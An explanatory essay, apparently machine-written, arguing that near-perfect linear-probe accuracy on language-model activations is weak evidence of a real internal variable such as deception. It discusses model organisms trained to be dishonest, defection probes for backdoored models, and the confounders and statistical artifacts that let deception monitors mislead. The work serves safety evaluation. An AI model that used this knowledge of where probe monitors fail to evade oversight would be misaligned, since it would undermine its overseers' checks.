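# Why high linear-probe accuracy is weak evidence of a meaningful internal variable

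## Linear probes and what their accuracy is taken to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes partway through processing an input. The network itself stays fixed during this training. The probe predicts a label from the activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a sentence is true. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the method in 2016 to follow class information through a network's layers. It is now a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and AI safety researchers hope to use it to detect deception or misalignment that doesn't show in a model's text.

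Linear probes often classify held-out data almost perfectly. They can tell a fine-tuned model's activations from those of the original model, or "deceptive" cases from "honest" ones. Such accuracy is weak evidence that the probe has found an internal variable, such as a quantity inside the network that represents deception, although some researchers treat it as the discovery of one. Two sets of activations can be linearly separable for many reasons, and several of those reasons are present in nearly every experiment of this kind, whether or not the network has any state that represents deception.

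### Activations, fine-tuning and model organisms

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position. It usually has thousands of entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions.

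A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if earlier training already made it an assistant.

Fine-tuning need not adjust all of a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves an original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + BA$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than one percent of the 16.8 million in $W$. The adapter is still part of the computation for every token of every input.

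Researchers often use adapters to make model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour so that researchers can study it. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two adapters for each of five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one only on correct answers to a set of questions and the other only on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari calls the outcome "synthetic dishonesty" because the training does not require the model trained on wrong answers to represent the right answer and withhold it.

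### Building a probe and reading its score

A linear probe assigns each activation $h$ a score, $w \cdot h + b$. The vector $w$ has one weight per dimension and defines a direction in activation space, and $b$ shifts the threshold. Two ways of choosing $w$ are common.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and then searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the true labels as probable as possible. With labels $y_i$ of 1 or 0, it minimises the cross-entropy

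$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)\big)\Big],$$

a loss that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. The alternative involves no search. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts, $w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$, so that the direction runs from the centre of one cloud of points to the centre of the other.

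Logistic regression and the difference of class means can give quite different directions. Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first is the label plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The class means differ only in the first entry, so the difference of means ignores the second and keeps all the noise. Logistic regression can find the direction $(1,-1)$, which subtracts the noise and leaves the label exactly. It uses any combination of entries that helps separate the classes, which is useful for classification but somewhat worrying when the probe is meant to measure something. Zolfaghari uses logistic regression for the headline scores and the difference of class means for the "direction of dishonesty", so the scores and the direction come from separate procedures.

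The relevant test of a linear probe is its performance on held-out data, meaning examples that the researcher kept out of its training. Separability is how well the probe tells two sets of activations apart on such data. The usual measure is AUROC (some papers write AUC), the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show what produced that order.

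### Two models, or one model with two kinds of input

Near-perfect scores come out of two experimental designs, and the designs have different weak points.

In one design, the researcher compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, or two fine-tunes with each other, and labels each activation by the model it came from. Zolfaghari's experiment used this design. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers for four of the five base models, and 0.9997 for the fifth.

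The two models differ in many ways besides honesty. Any training run changes the weights and so leaves a fine-tuning trace, a change in activations that the run causes whatever its data contains. A fine-tuned model has also adapted to the format, length and subject matter of its examples, unlike its base model. Comparing two models fine-tuned with the same settings removes much of this difference, though their weights still differ. The texts can differ too. When Zolfaghari ran the same procedure on the original models, before any of this fine-tuning, the best layers still gave AUROCs between 0.725 and 0.838. In each of those runs, a single unchanged model produced both sets of activations, so the separation must have come from the wording of the answers.

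The other design uses one model and two sets of inputs, such as prompts on which the model lies and prompts on which it answers honestly. Since the weights are the same throughout, a difference in training cannot explain the separation. MacDiarmid and colleagues use this design for their "defection probes", which flag misbehaviour in models with a hidden trigger at AUROCs above 0.99. The risk is that the two sets of inputs may also differ in other ways that the probe can detect. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the evidence behind claims of human-like misalignment, notes that high-stakes vocabulary, a villainous persona, a role-play framing or negative sentiment can set off a deception probe without any deception. It also points to the difference between text that researchers supply and text that the model writes itself.

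Each item on that list is a confounder, a property that varies with the label in the data, so a probe can use it instead of the intended concept. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the distributions from which two sets of inputs or activations come. A probe can separate its classes only if there is some distribution shift between them, so we still have to determine which shift it found.

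### From separation to a variable

The argument from a high score to an internal variable runs through four claims:

1. The two sets of activations separate on held-out data.
2. So the activations carry information about the label.
3. So they carry the concept that the label names.
4. So the model uses that concept in producing its output.

If a probe can separate the labels, the activations carry information about them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this precise using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$. Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Z$, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation $h$ is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than $H(Z\mid h)$, so a low loss guarantees high mutual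 information. For example, with two equally common labels, $H(Z)$ is one bit, so an expected loss of 0.1 bits means the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Processing cannot create information about the sentence, and under this assumption the vectors lose none. A strong enough classifier could therefore work out from the activations anything a reader could work out from the text, so its success is little evidence about the model. A linear probe's success is more informative because the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. It shows that the model has arranged information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but only information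 about the label.

A probe that predicts a label accurately may not have found the concept the label stands for, because many properties can share a label. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from their earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to predict whether a statement is true, with high accuracy, on datasets that contained no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France." On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that matched truth on the original data but not on negated sentences. Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but Herrmann and Levinstein expect other properties to be harder to separate from truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

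In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes for 148 objects on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, they then collected pictures that did not contain it but that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive class. The second probe for horses, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses and then tested on detecting them. Across all the objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for chance. Most of the accuracy above chance is therefore available to a probe trained on no examples of its object. The two probes' directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions), but some of that similarity is built in because the first probe's mistakes were the second's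 training examples. The result does not prove that the ordinary probes ignore horses, since a probe that tracks something genuinely horse-like could reasonably mistake a donkey for a horse.

An activation can carry information about the right concept without affecting what the model does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about which inks the printer had in stock. Someone who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets. The trace that a fine-tuning run leaves in a model's activations could well be like the information about the inks, in that an outside observer can read it but it doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

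### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier. In a typical decoding study, they show people two kinds of stimulus, record the brain's response with fMRI, and train a linear classifier to tell from the pattern of activity which kind the person saw. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the inference that tends to follow, that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They think the dictum is false, but they also reconstruct the best case for it, which is in some respects stronger for language models than for brains.

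The argument for linear probes is roughly that if a pattern of activity represents something, some later stage of processing must be able to decode it. Many theories of neural coding hold that later stages read a population of neurons by taking weighted sums. A linear classifier does the same, so it can stand in for those stages, and its success suggests that the information is present in a usable format. The format matters because the retina already holds all the information the visual system can act on, and vision rearranges that information until the rest of the brain can use it.

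The assumption about weighted sums closely matches the architecture of a language model. The components of each layer begin by applying linear maps to the (rescaled) activations, so a later component could in principle compute a probe's score in a single step. Researchers can also record the activations exactly, whereas fMRI gives a blurred and indirect picture of brain activity. There is also a philosophical argument for using probes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects them with informational theories of representation, which hold that to represent something is to carry information about it. On such a theory, a successful probe bears directly on whether a model represents something.

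The usual example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Yetman reports that its moves were legal up to 99.99% of the time. When the researchers retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, its moves in ordinary games were still legal 99.98% of the time. A memorised table of positions could not do that, so there was reason, independent of any probe, to expect some internal record of the board. Probes did recover the state of the board from the activations. Decoding is most persuasive in cases like this, where the model's behaviour has already made the variable likely.

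Ritchie and colleagues object to treating a classifier as a stand-in for the way the brain itself reads out information. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier has a good chance of finding any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where the encoding of line orientation is comparatively well understood. Classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI recordings of V1, but it is unclear why. The columns of cells that code for orientation in humans are about 2 mm across, while each recorded unit of tissue is more than 2 mm on every side. The signal might come from uneven sampling of the columns, from a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or from the edges of the stimulus. So even when the brain does represent what a classifier decodes, the classifier may be relying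 on something else.

In one study, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion. Failure to decode can also mislead. Recordings from single cells in macaques show that certain face-selective areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but a classifier using fMRI data from those areas could not recover it.

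Only part of this carries over to language models. The puzzle about orientation is due in good part to the coarseness of fMRI, whereas every activation in a network can be recorded exactly. Linear classifiers will still use any signal that helps them separate the classes, and an exact recording of thousands of dimensions gives them more signals to use. The architectural point establishes only that a later layer could read the probe's direction, not whether any layer does. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* illustrates a related gap with a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding worked, although the two schemes are different, because there is a systematic mapping between them.

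Ritchie and colleagues still support decoding, but want it tied to a model of how the rest of the system uses the information. In two of their examples, the distance of an activity pattern from the classifier's boundary predicted how quickly people categorised what they saw, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions implies. They do not consider a correlation between decoding and behaviour sufficient on its own, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain acts on without being the source of it.

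### What a meaningful internal variable has to do

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. A good probe is enough to establish the first criterion. Establishing the other two requires interventions, in which a researcher edits the activations and observes the output.

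Misrepresentation is the least familiar of the three. Suppose BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, a given activation misrepresents the word in this way only if changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun, and changing nothing else, makes the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. An activation with no information about parts of speech would not misrepresent anything, because a state must be about a property to be wrong about it.

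Yetman has a similar account but leaves this criterion out. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman replies that accuracy does not always bring success, nor inaccuracy failure. A person with an accurate map and a reversed compass will reliably get lost, while a map that has only the highways right is good enough for a driver who never leaves them. This seems correct about explanation, but it does not undermine the weaker requirement that error be possible. That requirement matters when asking whether a probe has found the model's own record of a fact, because if the model gets the fact wrong, its record should be wrong too. A truth probe that is right even on questions the model gets wrong has probably found something other than the model's own record of the facts.

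Belief demands more than representation does. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, all matters of degree:

- accuracy on questions where the model should have true beliefs;
- coherence, so that rephrasing a sentence leaves the answer alone and negating it reverses the answer;
- uniformity, so that the same way of decoding works across subjects;
- use, so that the model draws on the state when it decides what to output.

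They regard a separate misrepresentation criterion as redundant, because anything that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value. High probe accuracy bears only on the first standard. They see some weak evidence that current models fail the uniformity standard, because Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction for truth differed between positively and negatively phrased statements about the locations of cities. A supposed deception variable should also be uniform, so "deception" is too broad a name for one that works for lies about geography but fails for lies about the model's own actions.

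A meaningful internal variable is a state of the model that represents the named concept rather than something correlated with it, that the model uses, and that can be wrong. The two-model design makes such a variable hard to identify because every activation from the fine-tuned model has one label and every activation from the base model has the other. The label never varies within either model, so a probe that separates the two perfectly may have detected only a constant difference between them. To show that the probe has found a variable, a researcher would need to test the fine-tuned model on inputs where it behaves well and inputs where it behaves badly, and check that the probe's score changes with the behaviour.

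### How weak the evidence is

Evidence favours a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule makes it the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{concept})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no concept})}.$$

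Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher assigns a probability of 0.10 to the hypothesis that a certain layer of a fine-tuned model contains a meaningful variable for misalignment. If the layer does, a probe has a 0.95 probability of reaching an AUROC above 0.99. If it does not, the probability is still 0.90 because of the fine-tuning trace and assorted confounders. The probe scores 0.998. The likelihood ratio for a score above 0.99 is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.10 to about 0.105.

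This result depends almost entirely on the 0.90 probability that artifacts would produce such a high score. If that probability were 0.10, the same score would raise the probability of a meaningful internal variable to about 0.51. An AUROC of 0.998 can therefore be much stronger evidence in one experiment than in another. A score of 0.99 or below would have changed the researcher's estimate more than 0.998 did, lowering it from 0.10 to about 0.05.

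Suppose a researcher also runs a control that a real concept passes 80% of the time and an artifact 10% of the time. This could be a control task, which tests whether the probe could have learned arbitrary labels just as well, or a test of whether editing the direction changes the model's behaviour. Passing the control multiplies the odds that the concept is real by eight, raising the probability from 0.105 to about 0.48. The control alone would have raised it to 0.47, so the AUROC adds very little.

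The calculation assumes that the 80% and 10% still hold among cases that already have a high AUROC. A second control of equal quality would raise the probability to about 0.88, but only if it can catch artifacts that the first one missed. Testing for the same confounder again would add little.

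## Why activations in many dimensions separate easily

The calculation above assumed that a probe would usually score above 0.99 even in a layer with no variable for misalignment. We expect this largely because activations have so many dimensions. An activation with 4,096 entries gives a linear probe 4,096 weights to adjust, enough to fit any labels on a small enough training set. Testing on held-out data reveals this kind of overfitting. But tiny differences between the classes, spread over thousands of entries, can also add up to a nearly perfect score, even on held-out data.

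### Fitting arbitrary labels

Suppose a researcher takes $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and labels each one by tossing a coin. There are $2^N$ possible labellings. The number that a linear classifier can reproduce without a single mistake, if its boundary has to pass through the origin, is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

This is Cover's function-counting theorem, which Thomas Cover published in 1965 after presenting it in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. It requires only that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

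*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof of the formula for $C(N,d)$, the number of labellings of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions that a linear boundary can separate. The proof starts with one such labelling and adds a new point. If one of the separating boundaries can pass through the new point, nudging that boundary slightly puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so $C(N,d-1)$ of the old labellings extend in two ways. Hence $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$, and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

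Take the four corners of a square as an example. A probe's threshold $b$ acts like one extra dimension, so $d=3$ for a line anywhere in the plane. The formula then gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ separable labellings out of 16. In the other two, one diagonal pair of corners is in one class and the other pair is in the other class, so no straight line can separate the classes.

When $N$ is at most $d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so $C(N,d) = 2\cdot 2^{N-1} = 2^N$ and every labelling is separable. With 1,600 activations in 4,096 dimensions, for example, a linear probe can fit all $2^{1600}$ labellings. One of these might separate "honest" from "deceptive" prompts, while others separate prompts by whether they contain an even number of letters, or arbitrarily. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that the model represents the labelled property.

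The share of labellings that a linear classifier can separate drops sharply as the number of activations $N$ passes twice the dimension $d$. This share equals the probability that $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $d$ heads, so it is exactly one half when $N = 2d$. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 98% for 8,000 activations and about 1% for 8,400. Cover therefore gave a linear classifier a capacity of two random points per weight.

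Real activations are not random points, and Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) note in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* that Cover's approach has proved hard to extend to structured data. If the activations lie in a subspace of 300 dimensions, for example, the relevant $d$ is closer to 300 than to 4,096. For small datasets, though, we hardly need the theorem to show that activations separate easily. If the 1,600 activations are linearly independent, the equations $w\cdot h_i = \pm 1$ have a solution $w$ for every choice of signs, and that $w$ is a perfect probe for the corresponding labels.

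Cover also considered how a new point would be classified. The point is ambiguous if different boundaries that separate the training data put it in different classes. With 1,600 training points in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. With randomly chosen separable labellings, about one new point in ten is still ambiguous at 11 training points per dimension, or about 45,000 activations here. The analysis explicitly leaves out "bunching according to category", which is what allows probes to work with far less data. If the two classes form different clouds, a boundary between the clouds will also classify new points correctly. Coin-toss labels produce no such clouds, so a probe that fits them perfectly in training scores around 0.5 on independent held-out data. A high held-out score therefore rules out pure memorisation, provided that the held-out data is independent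 of the training data.

### Small shifts that add up

A high held-out score requires a real difference between the classes, but the difference can be very small in every single coordinate. Suppose that both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that their means differ by a vector $\delta$. Draw one activation from each class, and subtract the probe's score for the negative case from its score for the positive case. The result is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\delta$ and variance $2w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The AUROC is the probability that this result is above zero, which is $\Phi\big(w\cdot\delta/\sqrt{2w^{\top}\Sigma w}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The direction $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ makes it as large as possible, and then

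$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \Delta^2 = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

$\Delta$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the means, which is their distance in standard deviations after accounting for correlations between coordinates.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves these textbook results for linear probes and checks the assumptions on Llama and Qwen models. The AUROC formula needs only the probe's scores to be Gaussian within each class, a much weaker condition than Gaussian activations. In the paper's data, skewness was within 0.5 of the Gaussian value in 73% of cases and kurtosis was within 1 of it in 79%, so the formula should be a reasonable guide for most probes.

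Suppose the class means differ by only 0.1 standard deviations in each coordinate, and the coordinates are independent. Each coordinate contributes $0.1^2$ to $\Delta^2$, so $\Delta = 0.1\sqrt{d}$.

| Independent coordinates | $\Delta$ | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 6.4 | 0.999997 |

In any one of these coordinates, the histograms for the two classes overlap almost completely. A probe that uses all 4,096 coordinates ranks about three pairs in a million in the wrong order. The result would be the same whatever caused the shift, whether a slightly different prompt length or a training run that moved every coordinate a little.

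The table assumes the best possible direction, but a probe that estimates its direction from 1,600 examples separates the classes almost as well, even with 4,096 weights. If the researcher uses the difference of class means, with half of the $N$ training activations in each class, sampling error adds a variance of $4/N$ to each coordinate of the estimated direction, measured in units of the coordinate's own variance. This reduces the effective distance from $\Delta$ to roughly $\Delta^2/\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4d/N}$. With 1,600 training activations, the distance is 5.7 instead of 6.4, and the held-out AUROC is about 0.99997. Even 100 training activations would give an AUROC of about 0.98.

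### What correlations change

This example depends mainly on the assumption that the coordinates are independent, but the coordinates of real activations are correlated. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, and all 4,096 coordinates still shift by 0.1 standard deviations, all in the same direction, $\Delta$ drops from 6.4 to 0.32 and the best AUROC from 0.999997 to 0.59. This happens because the coordinates now share some noise, which does not average out however many of them the probe adds up.

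The same correlation can also make separation easier. If half of the coordinates shift upwards and half downwards, a probe can subtract one half from the other, which cancels the shared noise and leaves the shift. $\Delta$ then rises to 6.7, slightly more than with independent coordinates. So a large number of dimensions doesn't guarantee easy separation by itself. A probe does well if the shift is large compared with the spread of the activations in some direction. A larger space contains more directions in which this could happen, including directions along which the activations hardly vary.

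Ying and colleagues found some evidence that correlations between activation coordinates matter a great deal in practice. They used the similarity of two probe directions, weighted by the covariance of the activations, to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another. On a set of general language benchmarks, this similarity explained 94% of the variation in AUROC when they used the full covariance matrix, but only 0.2% when they kept each coordinate's variance and dropped the correlations.

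They also measured $\Delta$ and found values from 22 to 2,725 across their models, layers and datasets. Even the lowest would correspond to an AUROC indistinguishable from 1. These values certainly overestimate held-out separation, because the researchers computed them on the same half of each dataset that they used for fitting. Their smallest dataset had 371 examples, while the largest model's activations have 8,192 entries. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no variance in some directions, and the measured distance can become arbitrarily large. This is the same freedom to fit the training data that Cover counted. We can't infer from these measurements how large $\Delta$ is for new data, so the independent-coordinate example only illustrates what can happen and doesn't model any particular layer.

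### The probe as a two-sample test

Statisticians use a classifier two-sample test to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the test in five steps. The researcher labels each example by the sample it came from, shuffles the examples and splits them into a training set and a test set, trains a classifier on the training set to tell the two samples apart, measures its accuracy on the test set, and compares this accuracy with chance.

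If the two distributions are the same, each test prediction has a 50% chance of being correct. The accuracy on $n$ balanced test examples then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 400 test activations the standard deviation is 0.025, so an accuracy of 0.55 is two standard deviations above chance, and 0.99 is almost twenty. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with 400 examples at the 5% significance level would detect a difference between the distributions about 99% of the time, even if the classifier's true accuracy were only 60%.

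In one experiment, they applied the test, with a small neural network as the classifier, to machine learning conference papers from different areas. In every trial, it detected a difference between papers on Bayesian methods and papers on deep learning. When both samples consisted of Bayesian papers, it reported a difference in 0.2% of trials. The test worked as a two-sample test should, but its result doesn't show whether the two groups differ in vocabulary, notation or subject matter.

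A linear probe trained to distinguish a fine-tuned model's activations from its base model's is a test of this kind. It rejects the hypothesis that the two sets of activations have exactly the same distribution. Hardly anyone believed that beforehand, because fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations. In an experiment with one model and two kinds of prompt, the corresponding hypothesis was just as implausible, because the researcher chose the prompts to be different. Near-perfect accuracy also shows that the activations differ greatly along some direction, but not which difference between the models or prompts the probe detected.

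Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest learning more from the test by inspecting the examples that the classifier labels with the most and least confidence, and the features with the most weight. A researcher with a deception probe could read the highest-scoring transcripts. If they were simply the longest ones, that would strongly suggest the probe relies on length rather than deception. Inspection works less well when the intended concept and a confounder occur together in every transcript, because the same examples would score highest whichever one the probe used.

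### Separability as a measure of distance

Research on domain adaptation, which asks how well a classifier trained on one kind of data will work on another, uses the same score for a different purpose. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, measure how far apart two distributions are by how well a classifier can tell them apart. If the best linear classifier has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the A-distance between the two samples is

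$$d_A = 2(1-2\varepsilon),$$

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. Finding the best linear classifier exactly is computationally infeasible in general, so in practice researchers train an ordinary one and call the result a proxy A-distance. The probes that reached an AUROC of 1.000 in Zolfaghari's experiment correspond to a distance of essentially 2, the maximum.

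Ben-David and colleagues measured how well a classifier could tell financial news from abstracts of biomedical papers. With the original three million yes-or-no features of the text, it was wrong about 5% of the time, which corresponds to a proxy distance of 1.796. When they projected the features of the same texts onto 200 random directions, the error rate rose to about 44% and the proxy distance fell to 0.223.

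The aim was to train a program on financial news to label the grammatical role of each word in biomedical text. The random projection hurt this task too, raising the labelling error from 25% to 56%. But a third representation, also with 200 dimensions, used words common to both kinds of text to align the rest. Its distance was even lower, at 0.211, and its labelling error was the lowest of all, at 22%. It had removed most of what distinguished the two kinds of text and kept the grammatical information. The near-perfect separability in the original features therefore mainly reflected subject matter, which the task did not need.

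In this field, a large distance is a sign that what the classifier learned from one kind of text may fail on the other, because the distance is a term in an upper bound on the classifier's error in the new domain. But when the two domains are "honest" and "deceptive", the same large distance looks like a success.

### A label that no model has a reason to represent

A linear probe can score highly on a label that has no psychological or linguistic significance, as an experiment with tweets shows. The tweets came from Sentiment140, a dataset for training and testing sentiment classifiers. Its creators gathered 1.6 million training tweets that contained emoticons, then removed the emoticons and used them as labels, so that a tweet with a smiling face counted as positive. For the test set, they searched for tweets about chosen subjects, and people labelled these by hand. *Foundation Model's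 Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou et al., 2023) tests whether the two sets can be told apart using language models' activations.

They plotted the final-layer activations of six pretrained models along the two directions in which the activations varied most, using 359 test tweets. In five of the six models, the training and test tweets formed visibly different clouds, with some overlap in two of the five. The shift was therefore fairly large, unlike the imperceptible shifts in the Gaussian example. They then trained linear probes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify which set a tweet belonged to, using 200 tweets from each set. Both sets had equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, so sentiment could not help the probes tell them apart.

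On 319 further tweets, the probe for whether a tweet belongs to the test set of Sentiment140 was right 91.4% of the time. A sentiment probe, which the researchers trained on 300 of the hand-labelled tweets and tested on the other 59, was right 86.3% of the time. The gap means little because the test sets differ, but the probe for test-set membership did at least as well as the probe for sentiment, a property that people care about. GPT-2 has no obvious use for a variable that tracks test-set membership. It does have information about words and topics, which differ between tweets collected by emoticon and tweets collected by subject.

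Vargas and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The probe still identified the right set 86.9% of the time, whereas a sentiment probe on the random network was right only 57.8% of the time. An untrained network passes on information about its input in a scrambled form, and evidently this was enough to tell the two sets apart. For this label, nearly all of the accuracy above chance was available without any learned representation. Comparing against random weights takes little compute and can distinguish properties that training has made easy to read (here, sentiment) from those that were already easy to read.

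### Choosing the best layer

The figures so far assume that the researcher measures separability correctly. Two common shortcuts make it look better than it is.

A typical experiment trains a probe at every layer and reports the best one. If the researcher picks the layer by its score on the test data, that score is too high, because the winner is partly the layer with the luckiest test result. Suppose there are 32 layers, 100 test activations and no difference at all between the classes. Each layer's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 0.60 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller. (Picking the best of 1,000 random directions on the test data would inflate a score in the same way.)

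Selection of this kind can't raise a probe's score from chance to 0.99. It matters more for middling scores, such as the 0.725 to 0.838 that Zolfaghari obtained at the best layers of the original models, and for comparisons between a probe with many layers to choose from and a baseline with only one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that researchers may select models freely within the training part of the data, for example by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different portion, or fold. Researchers can easily choose the layer there and use the test part once.

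### Reusing prompts across folds

Reused prompts can do far more damage, because they bring back the memorisation that held-out data was supposed to exclude. This can happen because a linear classifier can easily pick out a single point in many dimensions. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved that among 2.7 million points drawn at random from a ball in 100 dimensions, there is a probability above 99% that every point has a linear boundary separating it from all the others. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) raises the number of points to more than two billion.

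Almost all of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Less than 0.003% of it is within 90% of the radius. Suppose a flat boundary cuts the ball at right angles to the line from the centre to a point near the surface, about 70% of the way out. The piece containing the point looks substantial in a two-dimensional sketch, but in 100 dimensions it holds less than one part in $10^{15}$ of the volume. The boundary therefore very probably separates that point from all the others.

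Gorban and Tyukin wanted to use this to correct individual mistakes of an AI system without retraining it. They note that a boundary isolating a group of $k$ unrelated points is likely to exist only if $k$ is smaller than the number of dimensions and the coordinates are not highly correlated, so their theorems do not imply that two large classes will separate. A single boundary may isolate many more points if they resemble each other, as activations from the same prompt do.

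Suppose a researcher samples eight answers to each of 200 prompts and records one activation per answer, 1,600 in all. The researcher labels each prompt "deceptive" or not by coin toss, so that all eight of its answers share a meaningless label, then shuffles the activations and holds out a fifth of them. Nearly every held-out activation has at least one other from the same prompt in the training data, since the chance that all seven others were also held out is about one in 80,000. If answers to the same prompt give similar activations, or in the extreme case identical ones, the probe only needs to memorise a label for each of 200 clusters, which is easy in 4,096 dimensions. It could then score close to 1 on held-out data even though the labels mean nothing.

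This is less of a problem when comparing two models that answer the same prompts, because each prompt appears under both labels and recognising it doesn't reveal the model. Reusing prompts still makes the result look more certain than it is. If the 320 held-out activations come from only 40 prompts, the standard deviation of a chance-level accuracy could range from 0.028, if the probe's predictions for each prompt are independent, to 0.079, if they are either all right or all wrong. Researchers avoid both problems by keeping all the activations from a given prompt in either the training set or the test set, and by counting prompts instead of activations when calculating the uncertainty. Prompts that are light rewordings of one template should count as one prompt.

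## The trace that fine-tuning leaves in activations

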